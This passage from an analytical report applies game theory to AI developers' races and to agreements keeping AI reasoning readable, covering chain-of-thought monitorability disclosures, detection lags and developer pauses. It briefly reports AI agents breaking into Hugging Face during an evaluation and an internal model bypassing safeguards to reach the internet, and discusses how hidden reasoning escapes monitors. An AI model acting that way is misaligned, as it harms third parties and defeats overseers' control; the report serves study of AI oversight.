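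In one simulated race of 100 steps, unsafe development dominated even though unsafe developers had a 50 percent chance of being found out in every round and a 60 percent chance of a setback. The prize was worth 10,000 units, far more than they could lose by being found out. Unsafe developers moved 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, so they finished in about 67 rounds. At 4 units a round, they could lose at most about 267 units, even if they were found out every time. In a race of a million steps, the round-by-round benefits mattered much more, and unsafe development became rare once the chance of being found out was high enough.

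In the longer race, how well retaliation worked also depended on the risk of an outside penalty. When detection was unlikely, developers that copied their rival's last move held out better against unsafe developers than always-safe developers did. When detection was likely, the always-safe developers held out better, probably because a developer that retaliates by becoming unsafe risks the same penalty.

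A fine based on a quarter's revenue might deter companies from breaking a comprehensibility restriction if they expect to compete for decades. It would do little if the next generation of models could determine which company wins. Rivals would then have to discover the defection early enough to stop the defector from winning.

### Seeing conduct and seeing capability

In the pacing model, a firm breaks the agreement by becoming too capable, so its rival only has to watch its progress. Under a comprehensibility restriction, a rival deciding whether to retaliate has to see whether the developer acts only on plans that people understand. The developer's capability is only indirect evidence of this, because a developer that is far ahead can keep the rule while a much weaker one breaks it every day. Seeing that capability can also make the race more dangerous.

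In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams trade safety for a better chance of winning, and learning a rival's capability can lead a team to choose less safety or more. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 0.5, and one has a capability of 0.6. If each team knows only its own capability, solving the model gives this team a safety level of 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. If it learns that its rival is at 0.55, a lead of 0.05, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent. If it learns instead that its rival is at 0.1, it can choose complete safety.

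Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often it reveals a close race and on how the teams would have behaved without it. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, revealing capabilities lowers the average chance of disaster from 56 to 42 percent. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, revealing them raises the chance from 19 to 23 percent. With that wider range and an enmity of 1, revealing them raises it from 33 to 42 percent.

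In a preliminary paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that this danger depends on an extreme assumption. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery and colleagues make winning partly a matter of luck and vary how much a small advantage improves a team's chance of winning.

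They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety does less to help a team win. Teams that know they are far apart become much safer, while teams that don't know where they stand keep taking risks. After disclosure, only closely matched teams still have a strong reason to cut corners, and the extra safety of the other teams more than offsets the risk they add.

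Their historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a nuclear bomb. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and urged delay for more calculations and tests. Emery and colleagues think that uncertainty about Germany's progress was partly why the government pressed on. Better information might have slowed the work, but they also cite Daniel Ellsberg, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was apparent.

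For a comprehensibility restriction, this suggests publishing capability estimates where several companies can share a market, but being more careful in a race for a patent or a military advantage. Evidence that a developer is following the rule would help in either case. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate completely. A report that a model can suddenly do much more without writing down its reasoning may reveal a change in conduct, but competitors can also learn from it how strong the model is.

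### What rivals can see now

Once a model is on sale, anyone with access can test it, but outsiders can see much less of what companies build and use before then. In early 2026, several developers gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to internal models and their unedited chains of thought for a pilot risk assessment. Competitors have no comparable access to each other's models.

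*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed about their models' reasoning by mid-October 2026. It updates an audit first presented in July at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop. Davies and Bearman rated the companies on five kinds of information, and all three companies received the same rating on each kind.

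| Information | What it helps to show | Disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture | Whether the model needs written reasoning for hard tasks | Partial |
| Legibility | Whether people can read the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches the computation | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor | Partial |
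| Uplift | How much reading the reasoning improves monitoring | Full |

A "partial" rating can mean that a company tested only one kind of task, or published the result in a research paper instead of the report that accompanies a model. Even full disclosures are hard to compare because companies use different tasks and measures. Most results come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

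Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding some of this. Competitors could train their own models on published reasoning, and the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share relevant architectural details with outside evaluators, but that such details carry a high risk of leaking. So competition gives developers a reason to hide the information that would reassure their rivals. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving the most sensitive material only to qualified third parties.

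Developers have disclosed some important changes. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models, and could do many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still found the model's reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

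A rival relying on the Astra report, though, would have learned that readability had fallen only when OpenAI released the model, after the company had designed and trained it. The rival would also not have learned whether OpenAI had deliberately traded readability for capability. The press has reported that the model uses a "looped" architecture, which can do more reasoning before it has to write anything, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

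Davies and Bearman hope that shared disclosure will reassure developers willing to preserve readable reasoning if others do. They admit that OpenAI released Astra despite the criticism its report attracted, which suggests that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to deter developers. Their argument about reassurance focuses on American developers, so it does little to reassure a company worried about a Chinese rival. Even complete disclosure on all five points would mainly show how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, not whether a company had acted on a plan that nobody understood.

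A company may not know that about its own systems, either, so rivals can't rely on it to tell them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitoring, which wasn't running at the time, would probably have caught them.

Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal would make some of the evidence available earlier. Companies would regularly report how much reasoning their architectures allow without readable intermediate steps, and outside experts would confirm the figures. The reports would cover released models and any research prototypes close to the frontier in capability. Companies would also report roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to designs that could hide more reasoning.

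The proposal suggests sharing and reviewing evidence about monitorability about every six months, and possibly sooner when a new design allows much more hidden reasoning. In the running example at *a* = 0.30, a developer needs 25 percent confidence in its rival if it would discover a defection after two quarters, and 52 percent if it would take four. Reports on prototypes could help more, since they might reveal a planned defection before the rival gained anything from it. But an architecture that allows hidden reasoning is only evidence of what a model could do, and the developer using it might have a good explanation.

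The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) also recommends that developers publish standardized evaluations of how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. Common measures would help rivals tell a real decline in monitorability from a change in testing methods, which matters if a reported decline could end an agreement.

### False alarms

A developer may retaliate against a rival that has done nothing wrong, because a model can become harder to read as an unintended result of training, and a sudden jump in capability may come from better data. A developer that judges conduct by capability will probably make this mistake more often, since ordinary progress can look like the gain from breaking the rule.

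Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends restraint permanently. Fudenberg and Koh use an equally severe strategy to sustain pacing at intermediate hazards when progress is hidden. The firms in their model observe released capabilities perfectly, so false alarms never occur.

Suppose the developers in the running example face a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each quarter, and both drop the rule forever when one occurs. Let *a* be 0.30, *δ* be 0.9 and the detection lag be one quarter. The risk of a false alarm has the same effect on each developer's incentives as reducing *δ* from 0.9 to 0.855, which is still high enough for each to keep the rule. But the agreement would last only five years on average, and the developers would lose 31 percent of what they gain from restraint compared with permanent defection.

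Shorter retaliation works much better here. If both drop the rule for two quarters after an alarm and then return to it, defection is still not worthwhile, and false alarms reduce the gain by only 8 percent. A single quarter would be slightly too short to deter a defector.

Developers could also wait for better evidence before responding. If waiting reduced the chance of a false alarm from 5 to 1 percent a quarter, they would lose 8 percent of the gain to permanent retaliation instead of 31 percent. But if it lengthened the detection lag from one quarter to three, the required confidence would rise from 13 to 39 percent, even before counting false alarms. Waiting therefore suits rivals that already trust each other.

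Prior trust also affects how a developer should interpret an alarm. Suppose a warning system catches 80 percent of defections and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A developer that was 90 percent confident in its rival should be only 36 percent confident after an alarm. If it would discover any further defection within a quarter, 36 percent is still enough to continue, because it needs to be only 13 percent confident. If discovery would take four quarters, it needs to be 52 percent confident, so it should drop the rule. Faster detection can make a developer more forgiving, because giving its rival another chance is less risky.

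Brief retaliation also requires a response that the developers can start and stop quickly. They can act on incomprehensible plans for two quarters and then stop, but if a developer retaliates by training a model to reason in internal states, the training may take at least two quarters.

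## Comparing the analysis with what developers and governments have done

No two rivals have yet openly adopted a comprehensibility restriction and then had to decide whether to keep it. The closest evidence comes from how developers have treated readable reasoning and from the times they paused or delayed work for other safety reasons. The relevant facts in each case are what the developer gave up, who was ahead, what rivals could see and how they responded.

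### Readable reasoning

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, researchers from rival laboratories, asked developers to protect readable reasoning. They wrote as individuals, and their request required no sacrifice from their employers. On new architectures, they suggested only that a developer might consider whether to proceed with one that nobody could monitor, and document its decision if it released the model. They also warned that a firm commitment to today's form of chain of thought could rule out better safety methods. That is a sensible reason for flexibility, but it left rival developers without a commitment they could hold each other to.

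The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was more specific in January 2026. It recommended that developers prefer architectures in which models have to write down long reasoning, at least until other tools give similar insight. Its example was a developer turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. This is an easy case because the developer would give up little capability. The preference also holds only "all else equal", and the Forum accepts that other considerations may override it. All else is seldom equal between competitors, so a developer could adopt a much cheaper architecture that hides its reasoning and still claim to have followed the advice.

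When OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, Gizmodo pointed out that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki and others said that the resulting alarm was unwarranted and that the company had limited its use of the new architecture. If so, OpenAI may have given up some efficiency to keep the model's reasoning readable, but outsiders can't tell how much.

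OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program". This is weaker than a commitment because it doesn't specify a level of readability below which the company would withhold a model. No leading developer appears to have publicly committed to keeping reasoning readable even if that made it less competitive.

Such a commitment may also require larger sacrifices over time. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two rough indicators of how hard a model is to monitor: how well it solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase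 a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

A developer that promised today's level of readability might therefore have to give up more capability with each generation. In the running example, both the absolute loss of capability and the position shift would gradually increase. An agreement that starts as an easy stag hunt could become a prisoner's dilemma even if neither side changed its mind about the danger.

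### From withholding a model to "pacing the frontier"

Developers have shown more restraint over releases and training runs. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, saying that its skill at exploiting software flaws made it too dangerous for the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic gave up part of its lead for safety, as the earlier analysis says a leader can. But the estimate is his own, and a company can still use a model for research while withholding it from the public.

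In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. They described companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge helps in a stag hunt because each developer has to guess how its rivals see the payoffs. Employees don't usually decide what their companies do, but the signatories included Pachocki.

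In August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads would remain paused until they met stricter security requirements, and that safety work would move to the new systems first. It had concluded that Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. This pause, the first that summer, had little to do with rivals. A company in that position may gain from pausing regardless of what its competitors do.

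In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei noted that some forms of the second would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

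The four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, which is the clearest case of one developer responding to another's restraint with its own.

Altman, though, matched a commitment to give evaluators access, which is a way of making restraint visible. An evaluator does not slow a company down, so a company gives up less by making this commitment than by pausing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies for the commitment but says that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, because doing so is expensive and inconvenient and the companies have intellectual property to hide.

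METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A rival could read METR's conclusion but not check it.

OpenAI paused again in September, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links the pause to an incident in which an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost", but gives no figure. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Players in a stag hunt face this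 uncertainty about what others will do, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same complaint.

Governments asked little of the laboratories, which signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September promising to police themselves. Because the accord is voluntary, it imposes no penalty, though even a small one would stop a lone defector in the running example at *a* = 0.14. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

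The White House also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each country learn of accidents sooner, but a state that quietly dropped a comprehensibility restriction would have no incident to report.

### October to December 2026

Developers kept releasing new models after the September promises. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, lists a new Claude model ten days after his first essay, an OpenAI model minutes later, two more Claude models in November and four Gemini models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. None of these releases clearly broke a promise. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training, and an Anthropic manager told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing". Because such a promise allows so much, rivals have very little to check.

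Anthropic then delayed its next model. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported several voluntary measures and proposed that Congress impose similar ones on every leading laboratory. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any model that advanced the frontier to help improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

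These delays can be compared with the efficiency a developer loses by keeping AI reasoning readable. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as assumed earlier, each delay sets a developer back by the same amount of time as a particular loss of efficiency.

| Delay | Efficiency penalty that costs the same time |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1-fold |
| 6 weeks | 1.4-fold |
| 60 days | 1.6-fold |
| 90 days | 1.9-fold |
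| 4.9 months | 3-fold |

Anthropic's six-week training delay took less than a third as much time as a threefold penalty would. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and made up some of the lost time, so the actual loss was smaller still. Six weeks is still a long time in a close race. Amodei puts the usual gap between leading American laboratories at no more than a few months, so the delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

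The 14-day wait is short, but it applies again to each frontier model. This makes it more like the permanent loss of speed in Fudenberg and Koh's model than a one-time delay. The legal wait would be longer, but a company might prefer it because laboratories' relative positions change little when all of them have to wait.

Competitors can see little of this restraint. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic's October prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so this is better evidence than an essay, but rivals still can't check the dates. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's announcement. Index funds were about to buy the stock, so the rise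 doesn't show whether investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic little.

OpenAI took a different approach in November, proposing limits for the whole industry. On 22 November, Pachocki published the company's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although this let competitors see how far OpenAI had got. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until people's ability to monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. This could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

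Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the call in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability.

This is probably the closest a leading developer has come to proposing a comprehensibility restriction for everyone. It resembles the open standard described earlier more than a ban on latent reasoning, since a good enough tool could replace readable text. The limit on perplexity would also restrain one source of hidden reasoning, because Pachocki and colleagues had found that models with lower perplexity could do more reasoning without writing it down.

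The proposal is a long way from an agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Perplexity is hard to compare across companies, because they test on different data and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. It also misses improvements from later training. The Vanguard USA (2026), in *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, found no sign in Pachocki's post, or in TechCrunch's report on it, that any other developer had agreed.

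### Why this conduct fits several games

Altman's quick response to Amodei looks like a move in a stag hunt, but it would make just as much sense in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The steady flow of new models also fits either game, if the players in the stag hunt don't trust each other enough to cooperate.

The pauses are hard to interpret because they were limited, and a developer could accept a short pause but refuse a lasting restriction while holding the same view of the danger. Suppose a developer expects its rival to keep racing, which by itself creates a 25 percent risk of disaster. If a short pause would shift 2 percent of the total value to the rival, the developer gains by pausing alone if that prevents at least 3 percentage points of additional risk. If a lasting restriction would shift 12 percent, it would have to prevent at least 18 points.

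OpenAI and Anthropic also had some reason to hold back that would have applied even without any rivals. OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own systems. According to Ya Libnan, many employees of both companies think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A company that agrees with them gives up less by withholding such a model, since releasing it could lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

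Public statements are weak evidence of whether companies face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, for the reasons already given about promises. Suppose an analyst thinks the two are equally likely, and expects a company to endorse a rival's call for restraint 90 percent of the time in a stag hunt and 70 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma. An endorsement should then raise the analyst's confidence in a stag hunt from 50 percent to only 56 percent. If the company instead matched a delay that required sacrifice and that outsiders could verify, and this was 50 percent likely in a stag hunt and 10 percent likely in a prisoner's dilemma, confidence should rise from 50 to 83 percent. These probabilities are illustrative, but the evidence so far is mostly public statements.

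### Reciprocity, or restraint while it is cheap

People who think developers are willing to reciprocate can cite actions as well as statements. OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators before any law required it, and published figures that competitors could use. Anthropic says it gave up part of its lead over Mythos. Both companies have asked for rules that would bind them. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are needed so that cautious developers don't suffer "a competitive disadvantage". A developer that wanted to exploit its rivals' caution would have little reason to want such rules enforced.

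Amodei also describes a way for restraint to spread without an agreement. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

In the running example at *a* = 0.14, a reputational gain of 0.005 for keeping the rule would make mutual restraint stable. The gain would have to reach 0.055 for a developer to keep the rule while its rival dropped it. The evidence for this reputational effect is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

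The opposing argument is that companies hold back only when they have little to lose by it. Anthropic kept selling new models while it delayed one that customers had never seen. Tech Trenches describes an earlier Anthropic promise to slow down if every rival did the same as a pledge that "never has to be kept". A company that sincerely preferred mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt, might make the same promise, but the condition is hard to meet. If four rivals were each independently 80 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all of them would do so is only about 41 percent.

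Tech Trenches also describes a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress and that leaked to the press in October. The bill would have let the government seek a court order to halt a model only when there was an imminent risk of very serious harm, and it would have overridden some state safety rules. In his November essay, Amodei called for much broader powers and left states free to go further. Soon after the leak, one of Anthropic's policy staff had promised to revise the language on state rules, so the company may have changed its position. Until Anthropic backs a specific bill, though, the essay is weak evidence of what the company would accept.

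The evidence fits the second reading somewhat better. Developers have matched each other's measures when these required little sacrifice or were easy to reverse, but no rival appears to have paused in return for Anthropic's delays or OpenAI's pauses. This doesn't prove they never would, because nobody has yet offered a restriction that would require a large sacrifice and that rivals could verify. A much better test would be for one developer to give up a more capable architecture because people couldn't read its reasoning, let outsiders confirm that it had done so, and see whether a rival did the same.

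### Who gains from a common rule

Some critics think the call for common rules serves the companies making it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from Cory Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had told the laboratories in September to police themselves without getting anyone's permission or forming a cartel.

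Amodei's law would apply only to companies at the frontier, so most small firms would not have to host evaluators or wait 90 days. That answers part of Sacks's complaint. But a newcomer would face these requirements just as it was trying to catch up, with far less money than Anthropic, which raised $81 billion from investors in November.

Even if the critics are right about the motive, the agreement need not be weaker. At *a* = 0.14, the two developers in the running example are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a common rule also keeps out newcomers, and this is worth an extra 0.02 to each developer as long as both obey it. The payoff from mutual restraint then rises from 0.475 to 0.495, which is more than the 0.480 from defecting alone. The game becomes a stag hunt with a required confidence of 79 percent. The profits that critics object to would help keep the two developers to the rule,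 at the expense of customers and excluded firms.

An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei therefore wants to combine it with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. These would reduce what China could gain by racing, so American companies could hold back at less of a disadvantage, even without an agreement.

If the two countries reached an agreement, the same export controls could make China less willing to keep it. In the earlier example with unequal rivals, a follower with 0.4 of the value would keep the rule up to a position shift of about 0.107, provided it trusted the leader. If the controls reduced its share to 0.3, that limit would fall to 0.08. Because its share would fall by a quarter, the controls would make China more willing to keep the agreement only if they also reduced its possible gain from defecting by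 more than a quarter.
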